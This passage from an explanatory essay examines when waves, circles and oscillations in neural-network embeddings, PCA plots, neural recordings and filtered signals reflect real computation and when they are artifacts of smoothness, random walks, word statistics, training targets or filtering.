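When the numbers and their sum each fitted into one token, however, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and κ stayed near chance. No sum exceeded 999, so none wrapped around, and the training examples would have been the same for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. In a test on six-digit addition, three-digit tokens again produced the peaks and the readable remainders, while a tokenizer that kept most six-digit numbers as single tokens produced neither.

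The number base mattered too. In networks trained on addition in base 15, probes could read remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Because 10 and 15 are each the product of two numbers without a common factor, the task splits into two smaller ones, but 16 can't be split this way. The explanation is plausible, but only one base failed. Base 9, which doesn't split, and base 12, which does, would be a good test.

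### Did earlier researchers infer too much?

Fu and colleagues call spectral peaks "a weak diagnostic" and write that earlier work often used them as a stand-in for readable structure. They are right to warn about spectra, but their description is only partly fair to the best-known earlier studies. Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also removed the waves from their networks and saw performance fall, which would not have happened if the networks had never used those waves.

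Zhou and colleagues went further than their evidence in other models. They took the peaks in GPT-J and Phi-2 as strong evidence that these models add with waves, but never tried removing those peaks. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, they had no activations, only the observation that 87% to 100% of the errors were multiples of 10. They suggested the same mechanism as a hypothesis, but a mistake in the tens column of ordinary written addition also gives an error that is a multiple of 10. The criticism is partly self-criticism, since Zhou and all three colleagues are among the five people who wrote *Convergent Evolution*.

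Claims that models share a universal representation of numbers need the same care. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models and found that they agreed perfectly on which 63 frequencies were strongest. Models trained on similar text would agree to some extent merely because the same numbers are common in it. Their stronger evidence comes from probes built from sine waves, which they trained on numbers in ordinary sentences and tested on numbers left out of training. In most cases the probes recovered the exact value more than 90% of the time, which word counts could hardly explain.

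### Readable but unused

A network can also hold a perfectly readable remainder without using it. *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee, 2026) built embeddings with a separate cosine-sine pair for each of several primes, so the remainder for each prime was available by design. For arithmetic modulo 15, a network should need only the pairs for 3 and 5. In tests, deleting the pairs a task needed cut accuracy by 0.60 to 0.92, while deleting the others mostly had no effect beyond noise.

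The same holds for probes in general. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations contained linguistic properties that the task did not require. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large features that mattered only to the probe.

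Fu and colleagues offer some evidence that readable remainders are useful. Their transformer trained on normal text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the second transformer couldn't learn anything about numbers from context, so the lack of readable remainders may not be what slowed it down.

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted change by adjusting the only four number embeddings in Llama 3 1B that their sine-wave probe decoded incorrectly, those of 0, 4, 977 and 999. Once the probe decoded all four correctly, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The model was therefore sensitive to something the probe measured, although four tokens are a small sample and the adjustment may have corrected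 more than the remainders.

In the same study, by contrast, the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B barely show the wave pattern, and the sine-wave probe reads them poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any other model tested except Phi 4.

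## Why does principal component analysis draw waves in data that have none?

When researchers apply PCA to measurements that change gradually over time, space or depth, the leading components often look like sine waves, even if nothing in the data repeats. Maxwell Shinn named these waves "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper, which found that either smoothness or small shifts of the same signal in time or space is enough to cause them. Both properties are common in data. A badly chosen filter can also create waves by altering the data, whereas PCA only describes the data in terms of waves.

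### Where the waves come from

Suppose we record the activity of many units at several times. PCA finds directions among the units, and researchers usually plot the activity's position along each direction against time. Apart from their scale, these curves are the eigenvectors of a matrix that lists how similar the activity is at each pair of times, so the waves must come from this matrix.

The similarity is shift-invariant if it depends only on how far apart the two times are. Take six times on a ring, so that the last is next to the first. Each has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the others:

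```
1    0.5  0    0    0    0.5
0.5  1    0.5  0    0    0
0    0.5  1    0.5  0    0
0    0    0.5  1    0.5  0
0    0    0    0.5  1    0.5
0.5  0    0    0    0.5  1
```

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, so the matrix is circulant. A cosine that completes one cycle over the six points has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. When the matrix is multiplied by this cosine, the first row gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the second gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. These are 1.5 times the first two values of the cosine. The other four rows also give 1.5 times the corresponding values, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5.

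This works for any shift-invariant similarity on a ring. Let c(d) be the similarity at distance d. The two points d steps before and after time t together contribute

c(d)·[cos(w(t − d)) + cos(w(t + d))] = 2·c(d)·cos(wd)·cos(wt).

Every such pair gives back the original wave times a constant, so the total does too. The same holds for a sine. For N points, the eigenvalue of the wave with k cycles is

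λ_k = Σ c(d)·cos(2πkd/N), summed over d = 0, …, N − 1,

which is the DFT of the similarities. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, finds a similar link for physical systems on a regular grid, where the eigenvalues are connected to the DFT of the sampled configurations.

The components are waves because of shift-invariance, but their order depends on how smooth the data are. If different times were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and PCA would not rank any wave above another. When neighbouring times are similar, slow waves come first, because neighbouring values of a slow wave are also similar. If the 0.5 in the example were −0.5, the fastest wave would come first.

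By this derivation, an embedding whose similarities depend only on distance around the circle would produce nearly pure waves whatever the network did with them, so the waves in Zhong and colleagues' modular-addition embeddings are limited evidence of how the network computes. Smoothness can't explain which waves dominate in such networks, though. A smooth embedding would have favoured frequencies 1, 2 and 3, but the lowest key frequency in Nanda and colleagues' network was 14.

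### What changes at open ends

A recording has a beginning and an end, so the first and last times are not neighbours. Replacing the two corner entries of the matrix with 0 turns the ring into a row. The kth eigenvector then has entries sin(πkj/7), where j runs from 1 to 6. The table compares the ring and the row before the average over time is subtracted.

| Component | Cycles, ring | Eigenvalue, ring | Cycles, row | Eigenvalue, row |
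|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (constant) | 2 | ½ | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1 (cosine) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1 (sine) | 1.5 | 1½ | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2 (cosine) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2 (sine) | 0.5 | 2½ | 0.38 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.10 |

On the ring, the sine and cosine of each frequency have equal eigenvalues, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. In the row, their eigenvalues are no longer equal, and half-cycles become possible. With other similarity patterns, the waves may bend near the ends, but this effect shrinks as the recording gets longer. The same mathematics applies to axes other than time, such as word sequences in which co-occurrence depends on the distance between words.

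### One bump, slightly shifted

Randomly shifting copies of a signal can make similarities shift-invariant, even when the signal is jagged. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generated a random list of 250 values, made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount, and applied PCA. The components were sine waves. Averaging over all possible shifts removes any information about where a feature lies, so the similarity of two positions can depend only on the distance between them. The eigenvalues then follow the power spectrum of the original list, so the first components are its strongest waves, whether slow or fast.

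Much smaller shifts are enough to create components that look like oscillations. Kobak and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, consider neurons that all respond with the same brief bump of activity, z(t), at slightly different times. If neuron i has strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i, its response is approximately

a_i·z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i·z(t) + a_i·τ_i·z′(t),

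where z′ is the rate of change of z. Without shifts, one component would describe the whole population. With them, PCA needs a second component that resembles z′, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. It therefore looks like one cycle of a wave, although each neuron was active only once. Larger shifts also bring in the second derivative, which has another turn.

If a bell-shaped bump shifts with a standard deviation of one fifth of its width, the second component has about 2% as much variance as the first. While the shifts remain small, this ratio grows with the square of their standard deviation.

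Kobak and colleagues thought that two components in their own results were probably artifacts of this kind. They had combined neurons from different recording sessions in a working-memory experiment, and the timing of the animals' responses varied between sessions. The second and third components related to the animals' decisions looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, compares PCA of smooth signals to a filter that keeps slow waves and discards fast ones. Very different signals can have similar slow parts, so very different datasets can have nearly the same components. Its example is three sets of points that share the same principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

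Shinn also showed that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. In cross-validation, a researcher finds the components in one part of the data and checks how well they describe the rest. Both parts are equally smooth, so the same waves describe both well. The waves are therefore reproducible, but they may still come only from smoothness.

The order of the frequencies gives a better clue. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and the slower waves explain more variance. In the paper's network, which was trained on data about atomic nuclei, the two leading components of the proton-number embeddings separate even numbers from odd ones. An even-odd split is the fastest possible wave over whole numbers, so it would have come last if the components had resulted from smoothness. The paper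 also reports a periodic pattern, but this is weaker evidence unless its period is one that smoothness would not favour.

### A random walk that seems to have a plan

The result can look orderly even when the data come from a random walk, which adds a random vector to the current position at each step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the principal components of such a walk when the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, n.

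In so many dimensions, each random step is nearly perpendicular to all the others. The similarity between two positions is therefore the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of the two times. This similarity is not shift-invariant, but the inverse of its matrix almost is. Away from the ends, every row of the inverse contains −1, 2, −1 around the diagonal. Applying such a row to a cosine gives

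−cos(w(t − 1)) + 2·cos(wt) − cos(w(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos w)·cos(wt),

so the components are again waves. The k-th completes k half-cycles over the whole walk, which means that w = πk/n. For small w, the factor 2(1 − cos w) is close to w². A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors but reciprocal eigenvalues, so the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, its share of the total is

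ρ_k = 6/(π²k²).

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The walk moved in a new direction at every step, but the data might look almost two-dimensional because the first two components together account for about 76% of the variance.

Plotting two of these components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that follows one wave horizontally and another vertically. If the first component is x = cos θ, with θ = πt/n, the second is proportional to cos 2θ = 2x² − 1, so the curve is a parabola. The walker seems to cross steadily from one side to the other along the first component, while it moves away and then returns along the second. The first and third components give an S-shaped curve, because cos 3θ = 4x³ − 3x. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched these formulas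 closely.

The result doesn't depend on the exact distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the last, leaves the 1/k² rule unchanged for long walks. A pull towards a central point eventually breaks the pattern. In walks of 1,000 steps, a pull of 0.01% of the distance per step made almost no difference, but a pull of 10% made the curves unrecognisable. PCA draws these smooth curves only when the walk's position stays correlated with its earlier positions over a large part of the recording.

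Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these walks with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. They treated the weights at each training step as one position on a path. In the middle of training, the path looked very much like a random walk, except that the first component held extra variance, a sign of steady movement in one direction. Yet the network was learning, since it reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lissajous curves can therefore appear both in a random walk and in a network that is learning, so seeing one does little to distinguish the two.

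### When the curves misled researchers

In the blog post *The purposeful drunkard*, an interpretability researcher describes being misled by this effect while studying modular addition with Nina Panickssery. They ran a sampler, a program that wanders randomly through settings of a network's weights, and plotted its path along the top two components. All their other measurements suggested that the sampler was stable, but the curve looked so purposeful that they concluded the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction. The researcher warned colleagues about the drift. A later test with a plain random walk produced similar pictures.

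The same post describes plots of activations across layers in which people had interpreted one component as a behaviour that develops with depth and another as a behaviour that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The first two components of a random walk have these same shapes. The residual stream adds up the layers' outputs much as a random walk adds up its steps, so its activations would trace such curves even if the outputs were unrelated to one another.

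A commenter on the post warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing every turning point. The commenter argued that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track its progress. The second component then tends to turn in the middle of the development, which may be far from the middle of the recording. The commenter had only part of a proof but had seen the effect in several systems.

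*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a turning point that other evidence supports. Small transformers had to predict the next value from prompts containing examples of a hidden linear rule, which was drawn from a fixed set during training. With an intermediate number of rules in the set, the transformers first approached a general method that works for any rule, then switched to one specialised for the rules they had seen. This switch appeared as a bend on a plot of the leading components of their outputs during training.

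The paper warns that a bend like this could be a Lissajous curve and treats it as meaningful only because a separate measurement supports that reading. Loss on rules outside the training set fell and then rose, reaching its lowest point when the second component turned. This happened after 9,200 of the 150,000 training steps with 64 rules, and after 14,700 with 128 rules. The shape of the curves also depended on which points in training the researchers included, so the plot alone would have been unreliable evidence.

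Another commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data. This is a weak test for phantom oscillations because shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the smoothness. A pure random walk would pass easily, since its first component holds 61% of the variance and the shuffled data have no comparable component. To be useful, the comparison data have to be as smooth as the real data.

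### Does the motor cortex rotate?

Neuroscientists have long argued about this kind of comparison. In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that the combined activity of neurons in monkeys' motor cortex, plotted as one moving point, rotates in the same direction during many different reaches for a target. They proposed that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the current state of the population largely determines the next one. On the older view, each neuron represents some feature of the movement, such as its direction.

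They found the rotations with a method called jPCA. Michaels and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, describe how it works. It averages each neuron's firing rate over repeated movements, uses PCA to reduce the population to six components, and looks for a matrix M that predicts how the state x changes:

dx/dt = M·x.

The matrix must be skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. In two dimensions, this leaves only

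dx₁/dt = −w·x₂ and dx₂/dt = w·x₁,

whose solutions are circles. The method can return nothing except rotations, so the evidence lies in how well they fit. Phantom oscillations can fit well too, since a sine and a cosine of the same frequency satisfy these equations exactly.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, argue that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak firing rates in a consistent order. They also used regression to obtain Lissajous curves from Churchland and colleagues' data, which suggests that a smooth curve in a projection is weak evidence of how the activity arose. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) supports their explanation. It reports strong rotations in a trained recurrent network and also interprets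 them as a by-product of units becoming active one after another.

Churchland and colleagues anticipated that their method might find trivial rotations, so they tested it on shuffled data. According to *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024), Michaels and colleagues later showed that these shuffles could not distinguish trivial rotations from meaningful ones. They simulated neurons that only represented movements, found rotations in the simulated activity too, and proposed a stricter shuffle that kept the correlations between neurons.

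Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham developed a more general test in 2017. It creates surrogate data with the same average activity as the real data and the same correlations across times, neurons and types of movement, but otherwise as random as possible. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019) explains that if the real population has structure beyond these features, the analysis should give a stronger result for the real data than for the surrogates. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021) uses three versions of the surrogates. The first matches only the correlations across time, the second matches those across time and neurons, and the third matches all three kinds. Comparing them can show which of these features accounts for a pattern.

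The surrogates are as smooth as the recordings, so they provide a direct test for phantom oscillations. *Neuronal travelling waves* reports that this stricter kind of control confirmed that the structure in motor cortex was not a by-product of simpler features. This is evidence against smoothness as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the one Lebedev and colleagues propose, because the surrogates don't preserve links between particular neurons and particular times, such as a consistent firing order. The rotations are probably a real property of the recordings, but their cause is still disputed.

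A negative result in this test needs care too, because the test is less sensitive when there are fewer signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) also compared neural activity with recordings of muscles and limb movements, which contained far fewer signals. When the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match, rotations that had been statistically significant no longer were, even though the neurons came from the same recordings.

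### An oscillation that doesn't depend on PCA

In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023) also found a ring using PCA, but their evidence for an oscillation started with single cells. They recorded hundreds of neurons at once in a brain region involved in navigation and memory, while mice ran on a wheel in the dark for 30 or 60 minutes. They compared each cell's activity with delayed copies of itself and computed the power spectrum of the result. They detected very slow oscillations in 5,691 of 6,231 cells (91%), but not in shuffled versions of the data.

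They then used PCA to order the cells. Each cell's contributions to the first two components define an angle. When the researchers sorted the cells by this angle, activity passed through the population in a repeating sequence, with each sequence corresponding to one trip around the ring. They found the same sequences when they sorted the cells by their correlation with a single cell, and when they used only part of the data to sort them. They found no sequences when they applied the PCA method to shuffled data.

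The number of repetitions is also evidence against a phantom oscillation. The slowest waves that PCA produces from a random walk complete half a cycle, one cycle or one and a half cycles over the whole recording, however long it lasts. In one example session, many cells had a period of about two and a half minutes, which allows about 12 cycles even in a 30-minute recording. Across 15 sessions, the researchers counted 421 sequences, an average of 28 per session.

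They also recorded from the visual cortex and from a region next to the entorhinal cortex while mice performed the same task. Some individual cells there had slow rhythms, but the populations did not form repeating sequences.

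## Can training data alone produce circles and waves?

For words, the shift-invariant similarity that produces waves in PCA can come from the text. January and February appear near each other about as often as November and December do, and months become less closely associated as the interval between them grows. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this regularity is enough to place the months on a circle, even in a model that only stores one vector per word. This circle needs counts of word pairs, whereas the peaks in number embeddings need only the count of each number.

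### From word pairs to a circle

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur close together. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from these pair frequencies. Their vectors approximately encode the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)).

An entry of M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 if they occur together twice that often. The model keeps the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, where d is the dimension of its word vectors. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

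Karkada and colleagues assume that for words on a common scale, such as the months,

P_ij = P_i·P_j·h(d),

where d is the distance between the two words on that scale and h is some function. Dividing by P_i and P_j allows for some months being more common than others. The part of M that covers the months then depends only on the interval between them, and since the year wraps around, its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

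In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval. Place the year on a line from −1 to 1 whose ends meet, and let σ be the distance over which the exponential falls to 37% of its starting value. If the scale holds many evenly spaced words, the nth pair of waves has the amplitude

a_n = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn,

up to an overall scale. The variance along a component is proportional to the square of its amplitude. For σ = 1, which is half a year, the first pair of waves therefore has

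(1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²) ≈ 3.7

times the variance of the second. It holds about 59% of the total, so a plot of the first two components shows a clear circle. (With only twelve words, the ratio is about 3.5.) A much narrower association, with σ = 0.1, would lower the ratio to 1.3 and the first pair's share to 20%.

The waves in the second pair complete two cycles a year. Adding one of them as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle shape, which researchers have nicknamed a Pringle.

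### Years and places

Historical years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. The amplitude formula stays the same, but the waves no longer complete whole numbers of cycles. For σ = 1, the first two waves complete about 0.65 and 1.05 cycles over the range of years. The slow waves give the curve its overall shape, and the faster ones add ripples. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, as with other smooth sequences.

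Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors built from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the pair counts and predicted the curves for the months and for the years 1700 to 2020. The predicted frequencies and relative strengths matched the measured ones well, though the absolute sizes usually didn't. Some words broke the pattern. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, and the curve for the years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail.

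The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, had similar shapes. When given only month names, it also misplaced May, but the distortion faded in later layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is". A theory based on pair counts can't explain this effect of context.

The same reasoning applies to maps. In both the word vectors and Gemma, most of the leading components for the 48 contiguous US states varied slowly across the country. Gemma's first component instead separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

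The theory also explains why linear probes can recover dates and locations. A sum of a few slow waves approximates a straight line, and for dates the squared error falls roughly in proportion to the number of components the probe uses. An accurate probe for the year can therefore result from word statistics, just as the curve does.

### Removing the link between months

The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month–month entry in the matrix to the value expected by chance, though they describe the test as removing every sentence that mentions two months. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would have largely reproduced the edited entries instead.

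Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has its own season t_i, and its probability at time t is

P_i·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives pair frequencies that depend only on the difference between two words' seasons. The season is a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that influences many observed ones.

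This makes the circle hard to remove. The eigenvalues due to the season grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but blanking out the months changes only 144 entries, so the leading eigenvectors barely change. The months stay in place through their links to other words. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

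### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory from shifts along a scale to other groups of symmetries. If pair frequencies stay the same when a group's symmetries rearrange the words, the word vectors consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations (irreps), matrices that generalise Fourier frequencies.

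Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One symmetry, transposition, moves every note by the same interval. Another, inversion, mirrors the notes and turns major chords into minor ones. When the entries of M that should be equal under these symmetries were replaced with their average, the result still explained 82% of the variation in M. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

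The strongest component was a wave of frequency 5 over the twelve semitones, so each semitone is a turn of 150°. This puts C♯ far from C, but G, seven semitones above C, is at 7 × 150° = 1,050°, only 30° short of three full turns. Neighbouring chords on this circle are therefore a fifth apart, as in the circle of fifths. A fast wave is strongest here because harmony links chords a fifth apart more closely than chords a semitone apart. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

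The third example is the night sky. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that several language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations would also contain higher-degree spherical harmonics (waves on a sphere). In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity with the predicted positions was 0.92 for the first degree and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of seven models had the harmonics in the expected order.

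The evidence that this sphere comes from word statistics is weaker. The researchers found the pattern in only four of 24 astronomy books, and they had selected those four because their word pairs tracked positions in the sky. About one of the 24 would pass such a test by chance. In the four books, the similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. The researchers also asked the language models about closeness in the sky, so the models may have worked out part of the arrangement from other knowledge.

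### Origin and use

The calendar circle is a real property of the word vectors, since December is close to January before anyone applies PCA. But a table of word vectors has no later layers, so nothing in it can compute with the circle. A language model trained on similar text may have a circle for the same reason, so finding one is not evidence that the model uses it. GPT-2's failure on calendar questions already suggested this.

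Even when a pattern in the embeddings comes from the training text, later layers can learn to use it, as interventions on the calendar circles of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed.

We need more evidence about where circles and waves in language models come from. Karkada and colleagues altered the pair counts only for word vectors, whereas Fu and colleagues retrained transformers on altered text. A comparable experiment on months would have to disrupt the seasonal pattern across the whole text, because other words can restore the circle.

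### Did the training targets create the grid cells?

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about grid cells. These neurons, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of the points of a hexagonal lattice laid out across its surroundings, so their activity is periodic across space rather than time. Researchers link them to path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements.

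In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation of why artificial networks develop such units. They developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their recurrent network received an animal's velocity and had to output the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each respond to a particular location. Many of its units developed hexagonal patterns when their activity could not be negative and the target for each place cell had a centre-surround shape, high at one location and suppressed in a ring around it.

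In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that these targets, rather than path integration, had produced the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even though a network needed only one sufficiently grid-like unit to count. Networks that had to output coordinates or plain bell-shaped bumps did not develop them. With centre-surround targets, the width chosen for the targets set the grid spacing. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as real ones have, the grids disappeared but the networks tracked position just as well.

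Both groups explain the effect with Fourier analysis. The similarity between the targets at two locations depends only on how far apart the locations are, so the components are again waves, this time across the room. The shape of the target determines which waves are strongest. In one dimension, take a bell-shaped bump and subtract another that is twice as wide and half as high:

| Wave frequency (radians per bump width) | Strength in the bump | Strength after subtraction |
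|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The plain bump's spectrum peaks at frequency zero, which corresponds to no pattern. Subtracting the wider bump moves the peak to a frequency near 1. In two dimensions, waves of this frequency can run in any direction. Sorscher and colleagues prove that a penalty on negative activity favours combinations of three waves at equal angles, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

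In their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues defend the two conditions as simple and biologically plausible. Their theory also predicts when networks will develop square or irregular patterns instead, which explains the results of earlier studies. They had responded directly to the criticism in 2022. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, they argued then that their theory already covered the critics' findings, that grids survived changes in the target width, and that plain bumps could also work with the right settings.

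Schaeffer and colleagues respond that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, and that grids were still highly sensitive to width between 8 and 20 centimetres. The new code did produce lattices from plain bumps, but the lattices were square, and they vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced dropout, which did not worsen position tracking.

The critics have the stronger case about the origin of the hexagons, because Sorscher and colleagues themselves obtained hexagons from a network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration. But Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, point out that centre-surround targets alone produce grids in two orientations, 30° apart, and that also training on path integration aligns them, as in the brain. They don't consider the need for careful tuning a decisive objection, since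 the brain could use the same settings. The more serious problem is that plain bumps describe real place cells better than centre-surround shapes do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Researchers also disagree about whether the trained networks use their grid units. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from their network, its position estimates became much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington report that two other groups, led by Schøyen and by Pettersen, found networks that could track position without their grid units, apparently by using units that respond in parallel bands across the room. A later analysis by Chu and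 colleagues suggests that these band units track movement along two directions, and that the network combines them into grids because the training targets reward it.

The two results may be compatible. Sorscher and colleagues measured errors at the output without retraining it, so removing grid units may have damaged the conversion to place-cell activity rather than the position tracking. There is more direct evidence that animals use real grid cells to track position. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment that disrupted grid cells while leaving other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

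## How can a filter create an oscillation?

Filtering a brain recording to remove noise can add waves that were not in the original signal. A high-pass filter removes slow drift, a low-pass filter removes fast jitter, and a band-pass filter keeps only one range of frequencies. A notch filter removes a narrow range, such as the power supply's hum at 50 or 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). Any of these filters can turn a sudden event into a series of ripples.

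### One step in, several waves out

In the definition that de Cheveigné and Nelken (2019) give in *Filters*, each output value y(t) is a weighted sum of several input values:

y(t) = Σ h(n)·x(t − n), summed over n = 0, …, N.

The weights h(n) are called the filter's impulse response because they are the output when the input is a single 1 surrounded by zeros. The step response is the output when the input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. It equals the running total of the impulse response.

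A filter with weights 1, 2, 0, −2, −1 blocks a constant input because the weights add up to zero. It passes waves with a period of six steps most strongly. Sending the output through the same filter again narrows the band of frequencies that pass.

| Passes | Power kept at periods 12 and 4, relative to period 6 | Output after a step from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% and 59% | 1, 3, 3, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 27% and 35% | 1, 5, 9, 5, −5, −9, −5, −1, 0 |
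| 3 | 14% and 21% | 1, 7, 19, 21, −6, −42, −42, −6, 21, 19, 7, 1, 0 |

The input changed once and did not reverse. Filtering it once produces a single hump, filtering it twice produces a full cycle, and filtering it three times produces a cycle and a half. This false oscillation, which engineers call ringing, lasts longer when the filter's band is narrower.

A sharp cut in frequency always has this effect. A single brief event contains waves of every frequency in equal strength, which all peak at the moment of the event and cancel one another at all other times. The cancellation needs the complete set. If a filter keeps every wave up to a cutoff frequency f_c and drops the rest, what remains is

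sin(2πf_c·t)/(πt),

which ripples at the cutoff frequency and fades only in proportion to 1/t. With a more gradual cutoff the ripples die out sooner, but the filter then lets through more of the frequencies it was supposed to remove.

By the same calculation, a filter that passes 8 to 11 Hz, a band that covers much of the brain's alpha rhythm, turns one instantaneous event into a burst about two-thirds of a second long, with about six cycles. De Cheveigné and Nelken applied a realistic filter for this band to a short 10 Hz wave and to pairs of isolated impulses. The output from the impulses looked, if anything, more like an oscillation than the output from the wave.

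Recording equipment can also introduce ringing before anyone analyses the data. It usually contains a filter that prevents aliasing by removing frequencies too high for the sampling rate. In one magnetic brain scanner with a very steep filter of this kind, a sudden change in a sensor produced a prominent oscillation that was probably absent from the magnetic field.

### Waves from lottery numbers

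Random noise can look rhythmic after filtering, even if it contains no sudden event. In 1927, the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky applied moving averages to random numbers from a public lottery. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, the result was a series of waves indistinguishable from business cycles. The English version of his paper is Slutzky (1937), *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*.

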